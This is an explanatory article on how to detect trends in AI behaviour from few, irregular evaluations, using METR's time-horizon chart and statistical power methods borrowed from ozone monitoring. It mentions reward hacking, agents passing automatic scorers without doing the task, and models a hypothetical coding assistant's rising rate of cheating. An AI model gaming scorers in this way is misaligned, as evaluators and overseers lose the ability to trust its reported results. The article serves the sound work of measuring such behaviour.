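# Detecting trends in AI behaviour from few and irregular evaluations

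## What a trend in AI behaviour is, and why the records are sparse

A trend in AI behaviour is a sustained change, over months or years, in what AI systems can do or in how they act when people test them. Developers, governments and independent evaluators look for such trends to learn whether systems are becoming more capable or more prone to misbehave, and how quickly. The records are sparse because people test an AI system when a new version comes out, when its developer grants access, or when someone has a particular reason to test it, rather than on a regular schedule. The resulting record may hold only a couple of dozen results, spaced unevenly over time, so anyone who fits a trend line to them has to ask how reliable it is.

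### Evaluations, items and runs

An *evaluation* is one dated test of one AI system on a set of *items*, where an item is a single prompt or task. A system can respond differently to the same prompt, so evaluators often try each item several times; each attempt is a *run*. An evaluation yields a *rate*, the share of runs in which some event occurred (such as a correct answer or a refusal), or a *score*, a number the evaluator calculates from all the runs together. A *release* is a version of an AI system with its own release date.

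The research non-profit METR, for example, runs evaluations on a large scale. According to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates from time to time, staff first connect the AI model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They adjust the set-up on a small practice set of tasks, then run every task in a larger set six times, for a total of about a thousand runs. Most of the tasks are software work, and METR has an estimate of how long each one takes a skilled person.

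METR uses the runs to compute a system's *time horizon*, the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, so the score reflects how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the AI system works on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a figure of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which means that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes.

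### Capability and tendency

A *capability* is something a system can do, and a *tendency* is what it does when it could do otherwise. For example, a system may have the capability to write a convincing lie, but how often it lies to a user who asks a plain question is a tendency.

The time horizon measures capability, but METR's runs also contain evidence of a tendency. An agent sometimes satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for this, first with language models and keyword searches and then with human reviewers, and corrects the results before it computes the score. The share of runs with reward hacking is evidence about the agent's tendency to cheat, and it could rise while the time horizon, which is based on honest successes, stayed the same.

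Capabilities and tendencies call for different kinds of test. To measure a capability, an evaluator tries to get the system's best performance by using a suitable scaffold, fixing spurious failures and giving each run a generous budget. An evaluator measuring a tendency needs to see what the system does without that help, and the result depends heavily on the situation. For example, a system might never cheat on tasks it finds easy but often cheat on tasks it cannot solve. A rate of cheating therefore describes behaviour on a particular set of tasks, and rates from different sets may not be comparable.

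Records of tendencies are also newer than records of capabilities. In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, METR said it hoped to begin systematically tracking unintended model behaviours in 2026. It had been publishing time horizons, a measure of capability, since March 2025.

### Two kinds of record

Some records follow one *deployed system*, meaning one named AI system as its operator serves it to users. The operator may change the system without renaming it, and repeated testing is a way to find out whether this has happened. The evaluator chooses the test dates, and only cost prevents regular weekly or daily tests. However, the evaluator does not control when the operator changes the system, and the operator may not announce the change.

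Other records cover successive releases, each of which an evaluator tests once or a few times. The developer determines when there is something new to test, and the evaluator chooses only which releases to test and how soon. Testing one release ten times gives a more precise measurement of that release but doesn't add another point to the trend.

Developers can keep a denser record of their own systems than outsiders can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a human two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI has published such figures month by month, while Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for only one period, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A single period can't show a trend. OpenAI's monthly figures cover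 real work inside the company, so the mix of tasks can change along with the agents, and the higher rate in October could partly reflect different tasks.

### METR's chart

The best-known record of successive releases is METR's chart of time horizons, which METR first published in March 2025 and extended point by point until May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Each system appears as one point, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis covers 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. They stress that the release dates play no part in computing the horizons, and that the chart's famous steep rise appears only when the horizons are plotted by release date. Each system was tested in around a thousand runs but contributes only one point to a fitted trend, which leaves 26 observations.

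METR added systems at irregular intervals. The log on its page lists additions on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, with gaps of one to 72 days between them. These are publication dates, whereas the chart uses release dates, which can be much earlier. After 8 May 2026, METR added no systems for more than half a year.

The records are sparse partly because evaluations are labour-intensive. The thousand runs take about a day in principle, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious runs, so an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some releases. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR gives priority to evaluations that help to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. It warns readers not to treat the result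 as a complete record of the most capable models. The systems on the chart are also not a random sample of those that developers released, which matters to anyone fitting a trend.

METR also had too few long tasks to measure stronger systems reliably. When it added Claude Mythos, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

Gaps in the past record are also hard to fill, because evaluators can retest an old AI system only while somebody still runs it or has kept a copy. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with earlier figures (METR, 2026). Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too weak at release to affect the trend.

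The May point, for Mythos, is no longer the latest. METR published an update 196 days later, on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week. Because that account is second-hand, the figure is best treated as approximate. The new points are also based on different tasks from the old ones, so an analyst can safely join the two series only if enough systems have attempted both sets.

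### Six releases and a line

To see how someone could misread such a record, suppose a coding assistant has six releases over two years. An evaluator gives each release 100 programming tasks, runs each task once, and counts the runs in which the assistant cheats.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating, out of 100 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

Cheating seems to have increased, and the increase could be a *trend* or a *step change*. A straight line that climbs from about 9 to about 16 passes within 3 points of every count. A trend like that would suggest that release 7 will be worse again. A step change fits the counts just as well, because the first three releases are near 10 and the last three are near 15. In that case, something happened between the third and fourth releases, and release 7 may be no worse than release 6.

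The step fits better, but with so few tasks this is weak evidence. If a release's true cheating rate is 12%, another hundred tasks of the same kind could easily give any count from 6 to 18. This is *item noise*, the error that comes from trying only some items and some runs, and it shrinks as the evaluator adds more. New items usually help more than repeated runs, because repeating a task that a system always passes or always fails adds nothing. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Items can also duplicate one another. METR's 228 tasks fall into 79 families, and results within a family tend to be correlated.

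If the evaluator used 10,000 tasks per release, item noise would almost vanish, but the counts would still not lie exactly on a line. The developer changes the training data or the method between releases, and one version cheats a little more than its neighbours for reasons unrelated to the long-run trend. These real differences around the line are *release scatter*. More testing of the same six releases can't remove them, and the only remedy is to wait for more releases.

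Additional releases may provide less information than their number suggests. If releases 4, 5 and 6 were all built from one underlying model, their high counts might be one chance result seen three times. This tendency for neighbouring observations to err in the same direction is called *autocorrelation*, and something like it probably occurs in real records. In a graph of Anthropic's models that METR published in November 2026, two unreleased models have the same dates as public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) takes each pair to be two stages of the same trained model. If so, those four points provide rather less information than four independent models would.

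An estimate can also be *precise* without being *accurate*. It is precise if repeating the exercise would give nearly the same answer, and accurate if the answer is close to the truth. Imagine that the coding assistant is a deployed system whose rate of cheating goes up and down from week to week but has no long-run trend. The evaluator tests it on a fixed schedule in the first year but only after users complain in the second, so the later tests fall in the system's bad weeks. With thousands of items per test, the evaluator would get a very precise estimate of a rise that never happened. Chang, Cooper and colleagues (2024) found, using four decades of ozone readings, that a longer record does not necessarily solve the problem (*Challenges in detecting free tropospheric ozone trends in a sparsely sampled environment*).

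The last term is *power*, the probability that a test detects a real trend of a given size. Suppose the true rate of cheating rises along the straight line described above, from about 9% to about 16%, and item noise is the only disturbance. If an evaluator repeated the two-year exercise many times, with the usual tolerance of one false alarm in twenty, they would detect the rise in a little over a third of the attempts. In the rest, they would report "no significant trend" even though cheating had risen by more than two thirds. When power is low, failing to detect a trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

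### Three views of sparse records

People who work with records like these disagree about how much weight they can bear.

The minimum-sampling view, from environmental monitoring, holds that a record can miss a real trend or give the wrong slope if measurements fall below a certain frequency, however many years it covers. Evaluators should work out the frequency they need in advance, based on the noise and the smallest change that would matter, and distrust slopes from sparser records.

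People who trust steep trends reply that larger changes take less data to detect. When a quantity doubles many times over the length of the record, they argue, a couple of dozen irregular points are enough to show that it is rising and roughly how fast. They accept that each point is noisy, but say that a rise of that size is much larger than the noise and that waiting for a denser record would mean ignoring good evidence.

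Others accept that the rise is real but consider its shape and recent pace unsettled, since the same few points may fit steady growth, a single jump or a speed-up in the past year. Decisions about AI depend largely on what is happening now, and analysts have the fewest data points for the most recent period.

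## How many evaluations a weak trend needs

People who hold any of these three views agree on how the smallest trend an analyst can reliably detect depends on the noise in each evaluation, the number of evaluations and the length of the record. When a behaviour changes by only a couple of percentage points a year, a two-year record is usually too short to show the trend, however carefully the evaluator tests each release.

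### The error in a fitted slope

Analysts usually fit a trend line by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the squared vertical distances from the points as small as possible. The slope of the line is the estimated trend, in points per year. If history could run again with the same true trend but fresh noise, the fitted slope would come out slightly different each time. The standard deviation of those slopes is the *standard error* (SE):

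SE = s / √( Σ (t − t̄)² )

Here s is the standard deviation of a single evaluation around the true line, t is an evaluation's date in years, t̄ is the average date, and Σ means the sum over all evaluations. An evaluation at the average date adds nothing to the sum, one that is a year away adds 1, and one that is two years away adds 4. Statisticians call an evaluation's pull on the slope its *leverage*, which is greatest at the two ends of the record.

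For eight evenly spaced evaluations over two years, the sum is 3.43 and its square root is 1.85, so the standard error is s divided by 1.85. Uneven dates change the sum but not the formula.

### The smallest trend that a test can find

Analysts usually report a trend when the fitted slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a false alarm in about one of every twenty cases where there is no trend. If the true slope is exactly at this cut-off, about half of the fitted slopes fall short of it, so the power (the chance of detecting the trend) is about 50%. For 80% power, the true slope must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, or 2.8 from zero. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the same figure, and add that power is 17% when the true slope is one standard error from zero.

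The multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the analyst already knows s. Usually they have to estimate it from the points' scatter around the fitted line, and a handful of points gives a poor estimate. By chance, the points may lie close to the line, which makes the noise look smaller than it is and a chance slope look convincing. To keep false alarms at one in twenty, the analyst needs a stricter cut-off from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of points and the 2 accounts for fitting the line's level and slope. With eight points, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.45 and the multiplier for 80% power rises to about 3.35. The multiplier is about 3.0 with sixteen points and more than 4 with five.

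This correction can change whether a design seems adequate. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, considered a plan to count California's sea otters from the air once a year for five years. He calculated a power of 0.72 for detecting growth of 10% a year. Two other ecologists, Link and Hatfield, objected that he should have used the t distribution, which lowers the power to 0.42. Gerrodette (1991), in *Models for Power of Detecting Trends*, replied that the normal distribution is suitable if the surveys themselves show how noisy each count is, and the t distribution if the only evidence of noise is the scatter of the points around the line.

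AI evaluations have some of each. An evaluator can calculate item noise from the number of items, but can normally estimate release scatter only from how far the scores fall from the trend line. The larger multiplier is therefore safer for a short series of releases.

### Why more items stop helping

The noise in one evaluation has two parts, and their variances add:

s² = (release scatter)² + p(1 − p)/m

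The last term is item noise, where p is the rate of the behaviour and m is the number of items, each run once. For a rate of 10% and 200 items, it gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If release scatter is 3 points, the total variance is 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, and s is about 3.7 points. (The 3 points are an assumption for the sake of the example.)

Only the second term, item noise, shrinks as the evaluator adds items. In this example the two terms are equal at 100 items. Item noise accounts for a third of the variance at 200 items and about a twentieth at 2,000.

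The item-noise term is an approximation. It assumes independent items, so it understates the noise when tasks come in families. It overstates the noise in the trend when every release is tested on the same items, because a set with unusually tempting tasks raises every score by a similar amount, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. The formula also works poorly for rates near zero, where most evaluations record few events or none.

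Climate scientists face the same limit. In *Climate Signal Detection Times and Constraints on Climate Benchmark Accuracy Requirements*, Leroy, Anderson and Ohring (2008) worked out how measurement error and natural year-to-year variation together obscure a trend. In *An objective determination of optimal site locations for detecting expected trends*, Kreher, Bodeker and Sigmond (2015) simulated upper-air temperature records for different instruments and measurement schedules. At one level of the stratosphere, reducing the error of each reading below 0.2 K barely improved the monthly average, because most of the remaining error came from the hours without readings.

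Ignoring release scatter is wasteful and, worse, can lead analysts to report trends that don't exist. Repeated measurements at one time reveal only measurement error, which Gerrodette points out is a minimum estimate of the variation around the line. Suppose an analyst has eight evaluations of 200 items each and calculates the standard error from item noise alone. If the behaviour has no trend, they will still report one about 26% of the time, rather than 5%. With 2,000 items per evaluation, the false-positive rate rises to about 67%.

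### A behaviour that rises by 2 points a year

In this example, the coding assistant cheats on about 10% of tasks, and the true rate is rising by 2 points a year. An evaluator tests eight evenly spaced releases over two years, using 200 items for each. With s at 3.67 points, the standard error of the slope is 3.67 / 1.85 = 1.98 points a year. The smallest slope the evaluator could detect with 80% power is 2.8 times that, or about 5.6 points a year. It rises to about 6.7 points a year if the evaluator has to estimate the noise from the eight results.

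The true slope is roughly equal to one standard error, so the power is about 17%, which means the evaluator would miss the rise in about five out of six such records. The table compares this design with three that require more testing.

| Design | Standard error (points a year) | Smallest slope found with 80% power, noise known | Same, noise estimated from the points | Power to find 2 points a year, noise known |
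|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 releases over 2 years, 200 items each | 1.98 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 17% |
| 8 releases over 2 years, 2,000 items each | 1.66 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 23% |
| 16 releases over 2 years, 200 items each | 1.49 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 27% |
| 16 releases over 4 years, 200 items each | 0.75 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 76% |

Using ten times as many items lowers the detectable slope by about a sixth, while doubling the number of releases lowers it by a quarter and takes far fewer items in total. *Time‐of‐detection as a metric for prioritizing between climate observation quality* (2019), a study of ocean acidification, likewise finds that frequent measurement can matter as much as accurate measurement, especially where conditions vary a lot. But an AI evaluator has less freedom to measure more often than an oceanographer does, because only the developer can produce more releases.

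The largest improvement comes from a longer record. For evenly spaced dates, the standard error is roughly

SE ≈ 3.5 s / (L √n)

where L is the length of the record in years. Doubling the number of releases in the same period divides the error by about 1.4. Spreading the same number of releases over twice the period divides it by 2. If releases keep coming at the same pace, a record that is twice as long also has twice as many points, so the error falls by a factor of about 2.8.

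This is because the total change grows over time, while the noise in each evaluation stays the same. After two years, the cheating rate has risen by 4 points, hardly more than the noise in a single evaluation. After four years, it has risen by 8 points.

It is very hard to make up for a short record by evaluating more releases. At the original pace of about one release every 15 weeks, an evaluator would need 16 releases over 4.3 years to detect a rise of 2 points a year with 80% power. Detecting it within two years would take 78 releases, or 51 with unlimited items for each release. These counts are slightly too low because they treat the noise as known.

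### How power grows in short series

Gerrodette expressed the same relationship in terms of the number of evenly spaced samples. His approximate rule for detecting a trend is

r² n³ ≥ 12 c² z²

where r is the change per interval as a fraction of the starting level, c is the noise as a fraction of the level, and z is the multiplier (2.8 for 80% power). Because n is cubed, power can rise very quickly. Suppose the quantity grows by 5% of its starting level at each interval and the noise is 20% of that level. Five samples give a power of about 12%, ten give about 62%, and twenty make detection almost certain. An evaluator with five releases may therefore be much closer to an answer than the first five results suggest, provided that the behaviour goes on changing at the same rate.

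The same rule helps decide how often to test. In the sea otter example, Gerrodette asked how many surveys would be needed to detect growth of 5% a year with 95% power, with two flights per survey. Annual surveys would require eight surveys over seven years, while surveying every third year would require only four but take nine years. Wider spacing requires fewer surveys because the population changes more between them.

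However, the otter population would have grown by 41% before the annual surveys detected the trend and by 55% before the three-yearly surveys did. If the trend is one that somebody might want to stop, such as a rise in cheating, the harm from that additional growth can outweigh the savings from running fewer surveys. The figure of four surveys also assumes that the noise is known in advance. Gerrodette estimated the noise from seven repeated counts in a single winter, which could not show how much the population itself varied from year to year.

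### How many years to wait

Environmental scientists often start from the trend they want to find and ask how long they must keep measuring. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, answer this for monthly records. They model each reading as a constant, plus a straight-line trend, plus noise. The noise in each month equals the noise in the previous month multiplied by φ, plus a fresh random error, so φ is the autocorrelation between neighbouring months. The number of years needed, Y, is then approximately

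Y = [ 3.3 × (σ / |ω|) × √( (1 + φ) / (1 − φ) ) ]^(2/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ω is the trend per year. The 3.3 is a multiplier like the 2.8 above, but for 90% power. It combines a cut-off of 2 standard errors with a further 1.3. The exponent of 2/3 appears because the standard error falls in proportion to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2.

Autocorrelation can add years to the time needed to detect a trend. If monthly readings vary by 10% and the trend is 5% per decade, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detection takes 16.3 years with independent noise and 23.4 years with an autocorrelation (φ) of 0.5. Positive autocorrelation produces long runs of high or low readings, which look like trends in a short record.

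AI evaluations rarely come once a month, so the formula needs a version for K observations a year. Weatherhead and colleagues' appendix shows how the variance of the slope depends on the dates. For independent noise and n years of data, the variance is about 12σ² / (K n³). In the monthly case K is 12, so the two twelves cancel and neither appears in the published formula. Restoring them gives

Y = [ z × (σ / |ω|) × √(12 / K) × √( (1 + φ) / (1 − φ) ) ]^(2/3)

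where z is 2.8 for 80% power or 3.3 for 90%, σ is now the noise in one evaluation, and φ is the correlation between one evaluation and the next. For the coding assistant, with σ at 3.67 points, a trend of 2 points a year, four evaluations a year and independent noise, the formula gives 4.3 years. If φ is 0.5, it gives 6.2 years.

Testing more often speeds up detection less than the formula implies for a fixed φ, because φ changes with K. Evaluations a week apart are likely to have more in common than evaluations three months apart. The table assumes that the noise drifts gradually, with a correlation of 0.1 between scores three months apart.

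| Evaluations a year | φ with drifting noise | Years needed, independent noise | Years needed, drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 52 | 0.84 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

With drifting noise, testing every week instead of every quarter saves only about six months, because most weekly scores largely repeat the previous one. Real evaluations would fall between the two columns, since item noise is mostly independent from one test to the next. The comparison applies mainly to a deployed system, where the evaluator can choose K.

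The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The trend is a straight line, and the observations are evenly spaced with no gaps.
- The noise keeps the same σ and φ throughout, and the analyst knows both.
- The analyst allows for φ when fitting the line.
- The record has enough points for the approximation, and for a multiplier taken from the normal distribution, to be reasonable.
- Nothing about the measurement itself changes.

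φ is hard to estimate even from monthly data. For ozone readings at Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that detecting a trend would take about 14 years. If φ was estimated from only two years of readings, the 95% interval ran from 9 to 20 years. Their formula for this interval is better suited to longer records, but applying it roughly to eight evaluations with an estimated φ of zero gives an interval of about 2.7 to 6.9 years around the coding assistant's 4.3. An evaluator planning a monitoring programme can therefore use the result only as a rough guide to whether the wait is nearer two years or ten.

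A change in measurement can do more damage. Suppose the coding assistant's behaviour stays the same, but halfway through the eight evaluations the evaluator adopts a new scaffold that raises the measured rate of cheating by 3 points. A line fitted to all eight results will rise by 2 points a year, the same as the trend in the worked example.

An analyst who knows when the change happened can estimate the size of the jump along with the slope, but the slope estimate becomes much less precise because the same points must determine both. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a jump of unknown size halfway through the record doubles the standard error of the slope and lengthens the time needed to detect the trend by about half. Measuring the same thing with both instruments for a period recovers much of the lost precision. METR created such an overlap when it re-estimated 14 older models on its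 enlarged set of tasks.

### Why weak designs exaggerate the trends they find

Low power also exaggerates the trends that analysts do detect. In the original design for the coding assistant, the standard error is 1.98 points a year, so a fitted slope must reach 3.9 to be significant. The true slope is 2, so every significant rise overestimates it by a factor of at least 1.9. The significant slopes average about 5 points a year.

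Gelman and Carlin call this factor the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. It is about 2.5 in this example. They show that it is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below 50%. When power is below about 10%, significant results also start to point in the wrong direction. For the coding assistant's eight releases, under 1% of significant results would do so.

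A much worse example of theirs is a published survey which reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle. Opinion polls suggest a real difference would be 2 points at most, and the survey's standard error was 8.1 points. A study like that has a power of 6%. When it finds a significant result, that result has the wrong sign 24% of the time and is on average almost ten times too large.

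The same filter can mislead people who read AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluator tracks 20 unwanted behaviours with the eight-release design, and all 20 are rising by 2 points a year. About three or four will pass the significance test, with an average slope near 5 points a year. A summary that lists only the significant trends would wrongly show a few behaviours getting worse quickly and the rest holding steady. Anyone who extrapolated those trends to prepare for the next release would greatly overestimate how often some behaviours will occur and underestimate others.

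An analyst can also easily miss the problem by calculating power from the fitted slope. If the analyst assumes that the true slope is the fitted 5 points a year, the power appears to be about 71% and the design looks adequate. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from outside the data, for example from earlier research on similar effects.

For the same reason, Gelman and Carlin object to basing a design on the smallest change that would matter. An evaluator might decide that only a rise of at least 6 points a year is worth acting on, and build a design that can detect it. If such behaviours typically change by 1 or 2 points a year, most of the trends the design detects will be exaggerated. The evaluator can still use the 6-point threshold to decide which trends would need a response, but judging how far to trust a significant result requires a realistic guess about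 the trend. When there is no earlier research on a new kind of behaviour, Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a wide range of plausible values.

The exaggeration comes entirely from selecting results by significance. The fitted slopes still average 2 points a year across all possible records, significant or not. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, says he would not typically use these calculations because he does not want to summarise results by significance at all. This surprised Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, because Gelman's article with Carlin recommends the calculations quite forcefully.

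The two positions lead to compatible advice for AI evaluations. Readers who see only the trends that passed a statistical test need some idea of how exaggerated those trends are likely to be. Evaluators can remove that need by publishing every fitted slope with its interval. With eight releases and noise estimated from the data, a fitted slope of 2 points a year would typically have a 95% interval from about −3 to 7.

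## The case for a minimum sampling rate

Power formulas assume that each observation is representative of its date. In ozone monitoring, each point on a trend line is usually a monthly average, which may come from only four days of readings. Many scientists who work with these records argue that every month needs a minimum number of readings, because an analyst with fewer can miss a real trend or get the wrong slope, even over decades. Researchers can test this claim using records from a few sites where people have measured ozone almost every day for decades. They delete most of the days, fit the trend again and see how far it moves.

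### A weak trend in a variable gas

The argument concerns ozone in the free troposphere, the air between the layer that the ground directly affects and the stratosphere. Many of the long records come from ozonesondes, instruments launched on balloons for about $1,500 each. Staff at most stations aim for one launch a week but often manage fewer. The station in American Samoa averages 35 launches a year.

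Chang and colleagues estimate that ozone at Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii has risen by about 0.9 parts per billion by volume (ppbv) a decade. A single night's reading differs from the mean for its month by 8 ppbv, or 20%, on average. An ordinary change in the weather can therefore shift a reading by as much as the trend does in nearly ninety years.

These deviations fade quickly, which makes frequent sampling worthwhile. *Impact of sampling frequency in the analysis of tropospheric ozone observations* (Saunois, Emmons and colleagues, 2012) examines ozone above Frankfurt, where instruments on airliners recorded about 75 profiles a month from 1995 to 2008. Each profile is a set of readings at different heights during one ascent or descent. The correlation between neighbouring days was only 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the height, and readings two days apart were close to independent. A reading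 every second day there gives almost as much information per reading as one every week, so a weekly schedule loses much of the information that more frequent sampling would provide.

To test the effect of sparse sampling, Saunois and colleagues thinned the Frankfurt ozone record to 4 and then 12 profiles a month, the usual range for balloon stations. At a height of about 3 km, the seasonal average could be wrong by about 10% with 4 profiles a month and about 5% with 12. Ozone at such heights typically changes by less than 8% from one year to the next, so the error from weekly sampling can hide these changes.

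They also built 200 artificial records at each sampling rate for the years 1998 to 2008 and fitted a line to each one. The slopes differed in size and sign. Six balloon stations in the region had recorded conflicting trends over the same years. In the free troposphere, the slopes from this one airport's thinned records varied enough to match any of those trends. Saunois and colleagues concluded that infrequent sampling might explain the disagreement, although they could not rule out real differences between the places or the methods. They called for measurements at least every two or three days.

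### Detecting a trend and measuring it

Chang, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical regularization for trend detection*, used 24 years of aircraft ozone profiles above western Europe, with about 120 profiles a month. They randomly picked between 1 and 20 profiles a month, fitted the trend at 15 heights, and repeated this 1,000 times for each rate. They treated the trend from the full record as the true one.

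They set two requirements. For detection, the true trend had to be at least twice the standard error of the slope in the thinned record. For accuracy, the thinned slopes had to differ from the true slope by no more than 5% on average. The table gives the number of profiles a month needed to meet each requirement with each of two statistical methods.

| Method | Detection | Accuracy, random days | Accuracy, evenly spaced days |
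|---|---|---|---|
| Each height fitted separately | 8 | 18 | 15 |
| All heights fitted together | 4 | 14 | 10 |

In their 2024 summary of this work, Chang and colleagues gave the first detection figure as 10 rather than 8. With either figure, the standard method needs about twice as many profiles for accuracy as for detection, and the better method needs more than three times as many.

The thresholds differ because ruling out a slope of zero takes much less information than estimating the slope accurately. Suppose ozone is rising by 2 ppbv a decade and the thinned record gives a slope of 3, with a standard error of 1. The analyst can correctly report a rise but would overstate it by half. Anyone who used that figure to check a climate model or a satellite might mistake the difference for a fault in the model or satellite.

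The second method in the table relies on ozone at one height resembling ozone just above and below it. Correlations are mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for heights whose pressures differ by no more than 100 hPa (roughly a kilometre in the lower atmosphere). The method fits one smooth surface over height and time, with a penalty for roughness. This largely smooths out a one-month jump in ozone at one height that doesn't appear at its neighbours, but preserves a jump that lasts several months.

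Smoothing halves the sampling needed to detect a trend but reduces the sampling needed to estimate it accurately by less than a quarter, because it shrinks the standard error without moving the estimated slope much closer to the true one. Chang and colleagues found that one or two more profiles a month improved the results more than their statistical method did. Even spacing also helps, since random dates can bunch together, but the benefit disappears when the gaps exceed about ten days.

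The detection requirement is lenient, since it corresponds to a power of only about 50%. More profiles would not have raised the power much, because the trend in the full record was only 2.3 times its standard error on average. The accuracy figures measure only how closely the thinned slopes match the full-record slope. Even a thinned slope within 5% of the full-record slope may not match the long-run trend, because the full record reflects the weather of 24 particular years.

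### Thinning a daily record at Mauna Loa

The Mauna Loa study of 2024 applied a similar test to a weaker trend. The observatory is 3,397 metres above sea level, and at night the air there is typical of the lower free troposphere. Only about 5% of the 15,341 nightly averages from 1980 to 2021 are missing. Ozone rose in a roughly straight line over the period. If the trend had bent, Chang and colleagues could not easily have separated sampling error from real changes in the slope.

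For the main experiment, they used data from 1990 to 2021. They drew a fixed number of nights at random from each month, averaged them into monthly means, and fitted a seasonal cycle and a straight line. To estimate the uncertainty of the line, they refitted it many times to randomly chosen blocks of the record, a method that allows for autocorrelation. They repeated this 1,000 times at each of six rates, from 2 to 20 nights a month. Then they counted how many of the thinned records showed a significant trend, and how many of those had a slope within 10% of the full record's.

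With four nights a month, roughly a weekly schedule, 40.1% of the thinned records showed a trend, but only 9.7% showed one within 10% of the truth. About three out of four detected trends were wrong by more than 10%. With twelve nights a month, the figures rose to 69.7% and 53.3%, so about one in four detected trends was wrong by that much. With two nights a month, none of the 1,000 records showed a trend within 10% of the truth. Each showed either no trend or a severely overestimated one, which tends to happen when only a large slope can reach significance.

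Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap does not reveal the loss of accuracy at lower sampling rates. The intervals from thinned records overlap the interval from the full record at both 4 and 12 samples a month, although the slopes are far more accurate at 12.

A clearer trend improves detection more than it improves the accuracy of the estimated slope. In a version of the record with a stronger trend and less noise, power reached 99.9% at a low sampling rate, but the share of accurate slopes was still poor. High power is therefore not enough for anyone who plans to use the slope itself.

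Chang and colleagues recommend at least three regular samples a week, or 12 a month if the days are random. In their supplement, which adjusts the trends for weather, they found that 12 random samples a month reduce the average error in the slope to 10%, and 23 reduce it to 5%. Eighteen a month was enough for 5% above Europe but leaves an error of 6.8% at Mauna Loa.

Each additional sample a month lowers the average error by about 0.6 percentage points, with smaller gains as the schedule approaches daily sampling. There is no sharp break at three samples a week, so the recommended minimum depends on how much error the users of the data will accept. A station that can't make three launches a week still benefits from making two instead of one.

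### Undercoverage bias

A station that launches once a week often does so on a fixed weekday. To test how this affects the trend, Chang and colleagues divided the 42-year Mauna Loa record into seven, one for each day of the week. Night-time ozone there has no weekly cycle, so the seven records are equally fair samples, but their slopes ranged from 29% too high to 46% too low. A clear trend emerged after about 30 years in the full record but had still not emerged after 42 years in the Tuesday record.

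Chang and colleagues call this *undercoverage bias*, the error in a trend caused by having few samples that do not represent the periods they stand for. They measure it as the difference between the thinned and full-record slopes, divided by the full-record slope. This bias can occur even when a chart has many points. Each weekday record has nearly 500 monthly averages, as many as the full record, so a formula that counts months would treat all the records as the same size. But each average in a weekday record comes from about four nights instead of about thirty.

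With weekly sampling, the four nights measured each month were often unrepresentative. The monthly average was wrong by more than 10% in 29% of months, and by more than 20% in 5%. Errors near either end of the record distort the estimated trend most, because those points have the most leverage. A few months of readings that are too high make a rising trend look flatter if they come early and steeper if they come late.

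Statisticians usually use "bias" to mean an error that does not average to zero, but undercoverage bias can average to zero. In the European experiment, the slopes from thousands of thinned records centred on the true slope. But a real station has only one record, and nobody can go back to measure the nights it missed. A better instrument would not remove the error, which would exist even if every reading were perfect.

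Such errors shrink slowly as the record grows, although researchers have often assumed that they cancel out over 20 or 30 years. A rough calculation shows how slowly. If nightly readings differ from the monthly average by 8 ppbv on average, their standard deviation is about 10 ppbv, and an average of four nights will typically be wrong by about 5 ppbv. If the errors in different months are independent, the standard error formula gives the following results for a trend of 0.9 ppbv a decade.

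| Length of weekly record | Typical error in the slope from missed nights | As a share of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.56 ppbv a decade | 62% |
| 42 years | 0.18 ppbv a decade | 20% |
| About 105 years | 0.05 ppbv a decade | 5% |

The actual slopes for the seven weekdays varied somewhat more than the 20% in the table would suggest, so the calculation may be optimistic. Even by this calculation, a station would need about a century of weekly launches to reduce this error to 5%. It could do so within a few decades by launching more often.

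### Ways to need fewer samples

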